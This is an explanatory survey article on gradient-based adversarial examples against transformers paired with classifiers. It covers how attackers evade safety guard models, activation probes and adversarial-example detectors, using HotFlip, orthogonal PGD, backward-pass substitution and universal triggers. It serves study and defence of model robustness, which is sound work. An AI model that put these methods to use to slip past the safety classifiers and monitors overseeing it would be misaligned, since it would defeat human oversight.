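# Gradient-based adversarial examples against a transformer combined with a classifier

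## The combined system and the path of the gradient

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model give a wrong output. Since 2013, researchers have used calculus to find such inputs for neural networks. A neural network is a chain of mostly smooth functions, so anyone who has its weights (the numbers set by training) can compute how fast the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. This list of rates is the gradient. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, using the same computation that training uses to adjust the weights.

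The method began with images and is harder to apply to language for two reasons. First, text consists of discrete units, so a small change can't turn one word into another. Second, the classifier is often only part of the system. It may sit on top of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, or it may check the text that a transformer reads or writes. In both cases, the two parts together determine the output of the combined system, and how far the gradient reaches depends on how they connect.

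### Tokens, embeddings and heads

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares ways of splitting a short sentence into tokens. The sentence is 36 tokens long when split into characters and 7 when split into words, but splitting into words requires a very large vocabulary and fails on any word outside it. Current practice is to use word fragments and keep single characters in the vocabulary as a fallback.

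The model stores each token's embedding, a vector of numbers, as one column of a large matrix E, so a token's embedding can be found by looking up its column number. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) equivalently defines the embedding as the product of E and a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. Attacks rely on this definition because the product has a derivative with respect to the one-hot vector, while a lookup by whole number has no derivative.

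The embeddings, combined with information about position, then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position take in information from other positions, or only from earlier ones if the transformer writes text. The vector at a position after a layer is called its hidden state, and the hidden states together make up the transformer's internal state. To write text, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

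A classification head is a small layer that turns the transformer's internal state into a class score. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts a special marker in front of every text and multiplies the final hidden state at that marker by a matrix with one row per class. This matrix contains the only new parameters, which for two classes means 1,536 weights added to a model with 110 million. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) uses an even smaller head, a single vector w with 1,024 weights for the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. Its output is the dot product z = w·h, where h is the hidden state of the last token. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), can then convert z into a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Because the head is so small, an attack on the score is in practice an attack on the transformer.

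### Small changes and free choices

Researchers use "adversarial example" in two senses. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the narrow one, in which an adversarial example is a slightly changed copy x̃ of a real input x, such as a photograph of a panda. The two look alike, but the network is right about x and wrong about x̃. The distance ‖x − x̃‖ measures the size of the change.

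In the broad sense, an adversarial example need not be an altered version of an existing input. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field had no standard definition and that his own required only that an attacker had designed the input to cause a mistake. The input counts even if the attempt fails, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100 per cent. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) used the broad sense as the basis for a contest. Attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously agreed was of a bird, or unanimously agreed was of a bicycle, and they won if the model confidently gave the other answer. The contest needed judges because a picture made from scratch has no label until somebody looks at it, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a panda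 keeps the original's correct label.

The broad sense is the right one for text filters because it describes what people who evade them do. A spammer writes a message from scratch, constrained only by the need to get the advertisement across. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use spam as their example of an attack that is constrained in content but not in distance from any original. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable to a human, and found no compelling case. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) points out a further difficulty with text, which is that permissible changes are hard to define. Inserting "not", for example, adds only one word but reverses a sentence's meaning. Text researchers still use the narrow sense mainly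 because it makes measurement easier. An experimenter who swaps one harmless word in a favourable film review can usually assume that the review is still favourable.

### Three arrangements

In arrangement A the classifier is a head on the transformer itself. For example, *PGuard* (2026), a safety system for models that handle text and images, uses the hidden state at a given token both to predict the next token and to assess everything up to that point, in a single pass. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on hidden states from a middle layer of Google's language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the detectors Google deployed. This arrangement is appealing because the transformer has already computed the hidden states, so the head adds almost no computation.

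Arrangement B has a transformer that generates text (the generator) and a separate classifier that takes that text as input. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes such a classifier, a language model with about 0.8 billion parameters. It takes a short policy, the user's prompt and the response as input, and its head outputs a probability of "unsafe" at each position of the response.

Arrangement C gives the same input to a classifier and a transformer in parallel. In the streaming system of the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the user's prompt goes to the assistant and the guard model at the same time, and surrounding software uses the guard's label to decide whether to interrupt. An adversarial example must get a harmless label from the guard and still produce the unwanted behaviour in the assistant. The system also sends each token of the assistant's answer to a second head on the guard,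 so it combines C with B.

### The chain rule from score to embedding

The gradient is easiest to follow in arrangement A. Take a single token with embedding e. The transformer turns e into a hidden state h, the head turns h into z, and the sigmoid turns z into the score s. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect of e on s is the product of the effects along the way:

ds/de = ds/dz × dz/dh × dh/de

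Here ds/dz is the slope of the sigmoid, which equals s(1 − s); dz/dh is the head's weight; and dh/de is the derivative through the whole transformer, itself a product with one factor per layer. In a real model the factors are vectors and matrices, but the rule is the same. Backpropagation multiplies them in order from the score back to the input. One pass gives the derivative for every number in every embedding and takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model.

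Suppose the transformer's input e, its output h and the classifier's logit z are single numbers, with h = 2e and z = 3h − 1. At e = 0.5, h = 1, z = 2 and the score is sigmoid(2) = 0.881. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105, so the gradient of the score with respect to e is 0.105 × 3 × 2 = 0.63. Because the gradient is positive, an attacker who wants a lower score should lower e. For a step of −0.1, the first-order estimate of the change in score is 0.63 × (−0.1) = −0.063. At e = 0.4, z is 1.4 and the score is 0.802, so the actual change is −0.079. The drop is about a quarter larger than estimated because the sigmoid grows steeper as the score falls towards one half. Attackers therefore take small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

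The loss is the number that an attacker tries to lower. In the toy example the loss is the score, but at a score of 0.999 the sigmoid's slope is only about 0.001, so it is better to lower z directly. The final decision would be an even worse loss. The detector of Kramár and colleagues outputs 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the gradient of its output is zero nearly everywhere. An attacker who has the weights can differentiate the score instead.

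The gradient also depends on how the head combines tokens. If the head averages its output over a prompt of a thousand tokens, each position contributes a thousandth of the gradient that enters the transformer. Some of the Gemini detectors instead take a maximum, which passes the gradient only to the position that currently scores highest. Another Gemini design sends prompts with middling scores to a second language model, which answers in words. The differentiable path ends there, at least for an attacker who treats the written answer as the only output.

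### Where the path breaks

In arrangement B, the gradient runs directly from the classifier's score to the embeddings of the text that the classifier reads. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used this gradient to help human attackers find errors in a classifier that filtered a story generator, by highlighting the words whose embeddings had the largest gradients. The attackers could write the story's continuation themselves, so the gradient didn't have to pass through the generator. The examples they found are failures of the classifier, whether or not the generator would have produced those sentences.

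An attacker who controls only the prompt cannot directly follow a gradient from the classifier's score back to the prompt. The generator's probabilities change smoothly with the prompt, but the generator then draws a token, and *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) identifies this draw as the step that is not differentiable. For example, if the generator would write "cat" with probability 0.60 and "dog" with probability 0.40, a slight change to the prompt might move these to 0.59 and 0.41. In nearly every case the word stays the same, and so does the classifier's score. Occasionally the word changes and the score jumps. Neither case provides a usable gradient, and always picking the most likely word does not help. Work from 2022 to 2025 found substitutes for the missing gradient.

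The gap is easy to overlook when the classifier takes both the prompt and the response as input, as in *HaloGuard 2.0*. Backpropagation then returns a valid gradient for the prompt, but this gradient measures only how the classifier's score for a fixed response changes with the prompt. It omits the prompt's effect on the response itself. In arrangement A, the gradient is complete when the head scores only the user's prompt, but it has the same omission when the head scores text that the transformer has written.

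In arrangement C, the guard's loss requires no sampled text, and an attacker can often avoid sampling from the transformer too by choosing a loss such as the probability of one fixed continuation. Both losses then depend on the same input, and because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the attacker can add them, perhaps with a weight on one, and descend on the total. The two gradients may conflict. If a change to the input lowers the guard's loss by 0.6 and raises the transformer's by 0.4, the unweighted total falls by only 0.2. Near a solution, the gradients can cancel completely.

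Adding the gradients also requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. Each gradient then passes back through its model's own embedding matrix to a shared one-hot vector. If the models tokenize differently, position 12 in one model's sequence may fall in the middle of a word in the other's. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which transfers safety labels from one model to another, handles this mismatch by matching positions using the decoded text. An attacker would have two gradients over different lists of tokens, with no direct way to sum them.

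### An embedding that belongs to no token

Even when the gradient is unbroken, it may lead to an embedding that matches no real token. In the toy example, the attacker can continue down to e = 0.15, where the score is 0.475 and the input passes a filter with a threshold of one half. But users submit text, and the toy's vocabulary might have only three tokens, with embeddings 0.5, 0.35 and −0.6. The nearest to 0.15 is 0.35, which scores 0.750, so the filter catches it. This rise from 0.475 to 0.750, caused by converting the continuous solution back into a real token, is the rounding gap. The token at −0.6 would have passed with a score of 0.01, but rounding to the nearest token doesn't select it.

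Real models have far more empty space. The smaller version of BERT has 30,000 token embeddings in 768 dimensions, so a point that gradient descent reaches will almost never be one of them. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) deals with this by moving each altered embedding to a token that points in nearly the same direction. But *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports an attack that worked when its embeddings were not restricted to real tokens and consistently failed once they were rounded to real tokens, because the nearest ones were further away than the attack could tolerate. Most methods that adapted the image attacks to text are designed to avoid this problem, either by using the gradient to choose among real tokens, as work from 2017 to 2020 did, or by relaxation, which replaces the choice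 of a token with a continuous mixture of tokens.

### What the attacker can see

All of this assumes that the attacker has the weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights, can observe internal states and can compute any gradient. With black-box access and scores, the attacker can send any input and gets back numbers, such as the probability of each class or token. With black-box access to outputs only, the attacker sees just the label or the text.

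The toy example's three tokens show how much each level of access helps an attacker. The white-box attacker learns from one computation at the token 0.5 that lower is better. An attacker who sees scores has to try another token, and finds that 0.35 lowers the score from 0.881 to 0.750. An attacker who sees only the decision gets "blocked" both times and cannot tell that the second attempt came closer. Any of them could try all three tokens, but with BERT's vocabulary, trying every option takes 30,000 queries for one position and 900 million for two.

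In a combined system, the level of access can differ between parts. Anyone can download an open-weights checker such as *HaloGuard 2.0* and compute its gradients, even when the generator beside it is a commercial model that returns only text. Outsiders cannot compute gradients through a head inside that commercial model, but the company that runs it can do so to test its own system. Outsiders can still build an adversarial example on a model whose weights they have and hope it transfers, meaning that the same input also works on the closed model.

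## 2013 to 2021: image classifiers, alone and with a detector

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made image classifiers assign wrong classes to pictures by searching for the smallest change to the pixels that would do so. They used a general-purpose optimiser and kept every pixel within its allowed range. Networks with a different design or different training data often misclassified the same altered pictures.

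Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Training minimises the cost J, computed here for the correct label, so an attacker wants to raise it. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises J. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

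"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argued that these attacks work because networks behave almost linearly and pictures contain a great many numbers. Suppose a linear model scores a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, which contains 150,528 numbers, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker moves each number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file records, in the direction of its weight's sign. Together, these changes raise the score by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.015.

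### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a version of this attack that takes many small steps, called projected gradient descent. With ℓ for the attacker's loss (for example −J), the update rule is:

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k − α · sign(∇ℓ(x_k)) )

Here x_k is the picture after k steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves the result to the nearest permitted picture. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can move to 0.49, then 0.48, then 0.47. A fourth step in the same direction would take it to 0.46, so the projection moves it back to 0.47.

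Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures and found that the final losses for each picture were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, so they trained networks on adversarial examples generated afresh throughout training. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46 per cent of pictures correctly under their strongest attack. This method, called adversarial training, held up when most other defences failed.

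Gradient-based attacks are easy to apply to pixels. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so rounding a continuous solution to a real picture moves each value by at most 1/510, or about 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experimenters often let the attacker change each value by 0.031, more than fifteen times as much, so the effect of rounding is usually negligible. Any combination of pixel values is also a valid picture.

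### One function for two networks

As attempts to make classifiers robust kept failing, researchers began to add detectors, second models meant to recognise adversarial pictures so that the system could reject them. An attacker then needs one picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector classes as normal. Arrangement C, where two models read the same input, poses this problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers.

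One of them was a separate network that, on handwritten digits, caught 98 per cent of the adversarial examples aimed at the classifier alone. To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function G. If the classifier has N classes, G has N + 1, and the extra class means "adversarial":

G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i for i = 1, …, N

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) × max_j Z_F(x)_j

Z_F(x)_i is the classifier's logit for class i, its raw score before conversion into a probability. Z_D is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the picture. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a logit of 4 and "dog" a logit of 1. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 4 = 6 and wins. If it is −0.5, the extra class scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and "cat" wins, just as it would without a detector. The construction works only if the highest logit is positive, since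 multiplying −4 by 1.5 would lower the extra class's score.

Carlini and Wagner could now run an existing attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier. The attack reduces the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target class's score, and adds a penalty for distance from the original picture. Because "adversarial" is one of the other classes, the target class can have the highest score only if the detector accepts the picture. The attack succeeded every time. The average change, measured as Euclidean distance over all pixels, was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the classifier alone.

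The choice of function matters because one constant balances the loss against the distance penalty, and no constant works throughout the search if the loss varies over several orders of magnitude. Logits vary much less than probabilities, so Carlini and Wagner built G from logits. They could not do this for a detector that ran the picture through the network 30 times, switching off random neurons each time, and flagged the picture if the resulting probabilities varied too much. This detector still caught 60 per cent of the examples made with G. Carlini and Wagner then dropped G, fixed the random choices in several copies of the network and lowered the target-class loss on all the copies together. This succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but they were still invisible.

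Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. The weakest used another neural network, or extra layers of the same one, to detect attacks. One of these read the classifier's hidden layers, much as a classification head reads a transformer's internal state, and attacking it through G increased the average change to the image by only 34 per cent. Keeping the defender's network secret did not help much either. To test this on a network trained to recognise adversarial examples as an extra class, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy on half of the data and the defender's on the other half. Examples made on their copy fooled the defender's 98 per cent of the time.

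### Conflicting gradients

A more common attack uses the weighted sum described for arrangement C, with the classifier's loss added to λ times the detector's. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that this often makes a detector look stronger than it is. The attack may use up its permitted change making the detector more and more certain that the picture is normal, while the classifier still gives the right answer. The attack also needs a value of λ that suits both the start and the end of the search, and such a value may not exist.

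A two-pixel example shows how narrow the range of workable weights for the detector can be. Suppose the classifier's loss falls fastest along a = (1, 0) and the detector's along b = (−0.8, 0.6), and a step of length 1 along either direction lowers the corresponding loss by 1. Because a·b = −0.8, a unit step along a also raises the detector's loss by 0.8. A step of a + λb, where λ is the detector's weight, lowers the classifier's loss by 1 − 0.8λ and the detector's by λ − 0.8. Both losses fall only if λ is between 0.8 and 1.25, and in a real network these limits shift as the image changes.

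Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two remedies. Selective gradient descent lowers only the classifier's loss until the classifier gives the target class, and then lowers only the detector's loss, switching back whenever the target class is lost. If the gradients conflict, however, each step undoes part of the one before. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other network. In the toy, the step for the classifier becomes:

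a − (a·b)b = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

This step is perpendicular to b, so it leaves the detector's loss unchanged to first order. It has length 0.6 and lowers the classifier's loss by 0.36, or 0.6 per unit of length, which is 60 per cent of the progress the attack would make by ignoring the detector. This percentage falls as the two gradients oppose each other more directly, and reaches zero when they are exactly opposite.

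The team tested both methods on four published detectors that nobody had broken. The table gives the share of attempts in which the classifier chose a randomly assigned wrong class and the detector did not flag the picture. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.01, and each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 5 per cent of normal pictures.

| Detector | Designers' own test | Selective | Orthogonal |
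|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (decoy weaknesses planted in training) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (reads hidden layers) | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (compares two classifiers) | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis (statistics of neighbouring pixels) | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. Against Dense Layer Analysis with the tighter limit, however, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal attack, and Bryniarski and colleagues advised against applying their method without adapting it to the defence. Their steganalysis result is less direct than the others because they rebuilt that detector with a small neural network as its final stage. As a defence against such attacks, *Fortify the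 Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applied adversarial training to the detector itself.

### Obfuscated gradients

Another difficulty was that the steganalysis detector sorts the differences between neighbouring pixels into whole-number bins. A tiny change to a pixel usually moves none of these differences into another bin, so the gradient is zero even though a larger change would alter the result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had shown that many defences seemed strong because of useless gradients of this kind. When a gradient attack fails against such a defence, the defence's designers conclude that the model is robust, although adversarial examples are as common as before.

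For steps without a usable derivative, they ran the real system forwards but substituted a similar, smooth function when backpropagating. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth, giving u, and a classifier then computes the score 3u − 1. The class changes when the score falls below zero. At a pixel value of 0.52, u is 0.5, the score is 0.5 and the true gradient is zero. Since rounding changes the value only slightly, the attacker treats its derivative as 1 and obtains a gradient of 3, which correctly shows that lowering the pixel will lower the score. The attacker then lowers the pixel in steps of 0.04. The first step leaves the score unchanged, because 0.48 still rounds to 0.5. The second reaches 0.44, which rounds to 0.4, and the score drops to 0.2. After five steps the pixel is at 0.32, u is 0.3 and the score is −0.1, so the class changes.

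The attack has to use the real function on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute on both the forward and backward passes, the attack became much weaker or failed. Treating the derivative as 1 is called the straight-through estimator, which researchers later applied to the text that a language model writes.

Backward-pass substitution defeated thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A network with this encoding was 50 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 under the designers' own attack, but backward-pass substitution reduced its accuracy to zero. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had seemed to raise accuracy under attack to 80 per cent. Backward-pass substitution reduced this to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent that adversarial training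 achieved alone. The encoding therefore made the adversarially trained network easier to attack, probably because the designers had trained it against a weak attack.

Randomness can also hide a gradient. One defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers called an attack that covered many of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples at each step and reduced accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero. A third cause of hidden gradients is a long chain of computation, which can make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by either using a simpler function on the backward pass or rewriting the problem in variables that avoided the chain.

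"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, succeeding against it 45 per cent of the time. Breaking one of them, a detector, did not require the new techniques, because it missed high-confidence adversarial examples made without any knowledge of it. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were adversarial training and a variant of it.

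Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a gradient is misleading. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks work better, the white-box attack is flawed. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had shown this sign from the start. Examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent, while its designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80 per cent. Two other signs are that random search finds adversarial examples that gradient descent misses, and that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the picture without limit.

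Designers of defences then began to run their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen defences whose papers included such tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so they concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Public leaderboards excluded defences with random or non-differentiable parts (a generator that samples its text has both) because these were too hard to evaluate reliably, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

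Adversarial training remains one of the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on normal images and does not protect against kinds of attack absent from training. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, gives a mathematical guarantee, but usually only for changes so small that larger ones would also go unnoticed.

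## 2017 to 2020: choosing token swaps with a gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) only swaps one real token for another, to avoid ending up at an embedding that belongs to no token. It uses the gradient to estimate how each possible swap would change the loss, then makes the swap with the best estimated effect.

### One backward pass for every swap

The estimate follows from the definition of an embedding as the product of the embedding matrix and a one-hot vector. For one position in the text, let x_v be the one-hot vector's entry for token v, and let e_v be that token's embedding. The embedding at that position is then e = Σ x_v e_v, summed over the vocabulary. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss ℓ with respect to e, which backpropagation supplies. By the chain rule, the derivative for each entry is:

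∂ℓ/∂x_v = g · e_v

This derivative exists for every token in the vocabulary, although only one entry of x is 1 and the rest are 0. Swapping token a for token b lowers x_a from 1 to 0 and raises x_b from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is:

Δℓ ≈ ∂ℓ/∂x_b − ∂ℓ/∂x_a = g · (e_b − e_a)

One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass computes g at every position. Estimating each swap's effect on the loss then takes one dot product. A text of 100 tokens has about three million possible swaps with BERT's vocabulary of 30,000, and finding the true loss for each would take a separate forward pass.

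At a given position, g · e_a is the same for every candidate, so an attacker can rank candidates by g · e_b alone. To compare candidates across positions, the attacker has to subtract g · e_a from g · e_b. Suppose that g · e is 5 for the current token and 3 for the best replacement at one position, and 1 and 0 at another. The second position has the lower g · e_b, but the swap at the first position gives a larger estimated drop in loss, 2 rather than 1.

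HotFlip's tokens were single characters, which the attack could insert and delete as well as swap. Inserting a character pushes the rest of the word to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treated an insertion as a series of swaps, one for each character that moves, and added up the estimates. They treated deletion the same way, with the characters moving left. They divided each total by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps, so that an edit would not score higher merely because it involved more swaps.

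### HotFlip on news articles

A single swap often doesn't change a classifier's decision, so HotFlip uses beam search to combine several. At each step, it computes a new gradient for each of the b most promising altered texts, extends each text by one more change, and keeps the best b results. It scores a series of changes by adding their estimates, each computed on the text just before that change. A search with a beam width of 10 and 20 changes needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. For a text of 300 characters and an alphabet of 70, the same search would take about 4.2 million forward passes if it tested every swap exactly.

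Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The classifier reads text character by character with convolutional and recurrent layers, and is not a transformer. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could alter at most 10 per cent of an article's characters. It was not allowed to turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because readers can usually recover the original word from a misspelling but not from a different word.

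HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong class with a confidence of at least 0.9 for more than 90 per cent of articles. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18 per cent of the characters. A black-box attack that tried random character changes succeeded much less often. The altered texts hardly affected crowd workers, whose median accuracy in classifying the articles fell from 87.49 per cent on clean texts to 85.71 per cent on altered ones.

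Because the estimates take little compute, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also use them for adversarial training. This reduced the attack success rate from 98.16 to 69.32 per cent and slightly reduced the error rate on clean articles, from 8.27 to 7.65 per cent. Training on random character changes left the attack success rate at 95.63 per cent, and adding adversarial noise to the embeddings, which produces inputs that match no real text, left it at 87.43 per cent. The attack still succeeded most of the time against even the best of these classifiers. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed this mainly to having trained it against a faster and weaker attack, which computed the gradient only once and made all the top-ranked swaps together.

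Whole words were much harder to swap without changing a text's meaning. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have the same part of speech and similar embeddings (a cosine similarity above 0.8). They also did not replace common function words. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2 per cent of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

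### Where the estimate fails

A first-order estimate is reliable for small changes, but a swap can move an embedding a long way. The loss f(e) = e₁² + e₂, for an embedding with two numbers, shows what can go wrong. The current token is at (1, 0), where f = 1 and the gradient is (2e₁, 1) = (2, 1). The attacker wants to lower f and has three candidates:

| Candidate | Difference from (1, 0) | Predicted change | True change |
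|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (−3, 0) | −6 | +3 |
| (0.5, −1) | (−0.5, −1) | −2 | −1.75 |
| (0, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The top-ranked swap raises the loss from 1 to 4. The estimate is linear, but f curves upwards along the first coordinate, so the estimate is too low by exactly the square of the distance moved in that direction. The error is 9 for the first candidate, 0.25 for the second and 1 for the third. Recomputing the gradient after the bad swap does not help. At (−2, 0) the gradient is (−4, 1), and the top-ranked swap is back to (1, 0), with a predicted change of −12. A greedy search that always makes the top-ranked swap without checking the actual loss will alternate between these two tokens forever.

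The remedy is to use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one. In the toy example, this takes three forward passes and finds that (0.5, −1) gives the lowest loss. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) measured the benefit on a classifier for toxic comments. HotFlip with a beam width of 10 needed an average of 4.5 character changes to get a toxic comment past the classifier. A version that used the estimates to discard unpromising swaps and computed the true scores of the rest needed 3.2, but an attack took 2.8 times as long.

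Unchecked estimates still did far better than random changes, which took 56 flips on average. Replacing the character that the classifier's attention layer weighted most with a random one took 71. Gil and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate the more careful search. It needed about 5 flips and no gradient, and ran 19 to 39 times as fast as HotFlip with beam search. Comments that the network had altered to fool the researchers' own classifier also changed the output label of a commercial toxicity filter, whose weights they did not have, in 42 per cent of 136 cases.

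Another remedy is to consider only nearby tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searched for tokens that a language model cannot repeat when asked, by looking for those that made its next prediction most uncertain. At each step it applied the estimate only to the 32 tokens whose embeddings were closest to the current token's, then computed the true uncertainty for the 8 with the best estimates. In the toy example, (−2, 0) is 3 units away and the other two candidates are each about 1.1 away, so a search among the two nearest would never consider the bad swap. It would also miss a distant token that was better.

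Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *TAO-Attack* that the dot product mixes direction with step size, so a distant token can outrank a nearer one that lies closer to the direction of steepest descent. Ranking by direction alone would not fix the toy example, because (−2, 0) also makes the smallest angle with the downhill direction.

How often real models behave like the toy depends on the model and the loss. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) write that such searches assume the gradient at a token's entry predicts the effect of swapping that token in. They looked for harmless prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their baseline, a search published in 2023 that re-scores a shortlist, was strongly affected by its starting text. They therefore began with a gradient-free search and switched to gradient-based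 swaps later.

### One trigger for many inputs

HotFlip attacks one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a few tokens that would make a model fail when placed in front of any input. These triggers are adversarial examples in the broad sense. Anyone who finds one can share it with people who have neither the weights nor the skill to compute a gradient.

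The loss is now an average over many inputs. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can place the same trigger in front of a batch of film reviews, compute the gradient at each trigger position for each review, and average:

Δℓ ≈ ḡ · (e_b − e_a), where ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_n)/n

Suppose one swap changes the loss by an estimated −3 on one review and +1 on another, while a second swap changes it by −1.5 on both. The averages are −1 and −1.5, so the second swap, which helps on both reviews, ranks higher. Wallace and colleagues started from a neutral trigger such as "the the the". At each position, they computed the real loss on the batch for the 20 or so tokens with the best estimates and kept the best one. They also tried taking small steps in embedding space and rounding to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly.

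Their first target was a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They barred the search from using sentiment words, to rule out trivial solutions such as putting "amazing" in front of a bad review. One trigger word reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 46 per cent, three words reduced it to 29.1 per cent, and ten words to 13 per cent.

The largest drops in accuracy came from a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two models and searched for a single word to put in front of the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, the best word reduced the accuracy of both models from about 89 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent. A third model, which was not used in the search and had a different kind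 of embedding, fell from 90.88 to 0.5 per cent.

The data explains this near-perfect transfer better than the gradient does. All three models had learned from the same collection of sentence pairs, in which certain words, mostly negative ones, occur far more often in contradictions. Wallace and colleagues picked three of these words by counting alone, and each reduced the accuracy of one of the models to between 1.45 and 3.77 per cent. Someone with only the training data could have done almost as much damage. Triggers also had little success on pairs that were already contradictions, where they reduced accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

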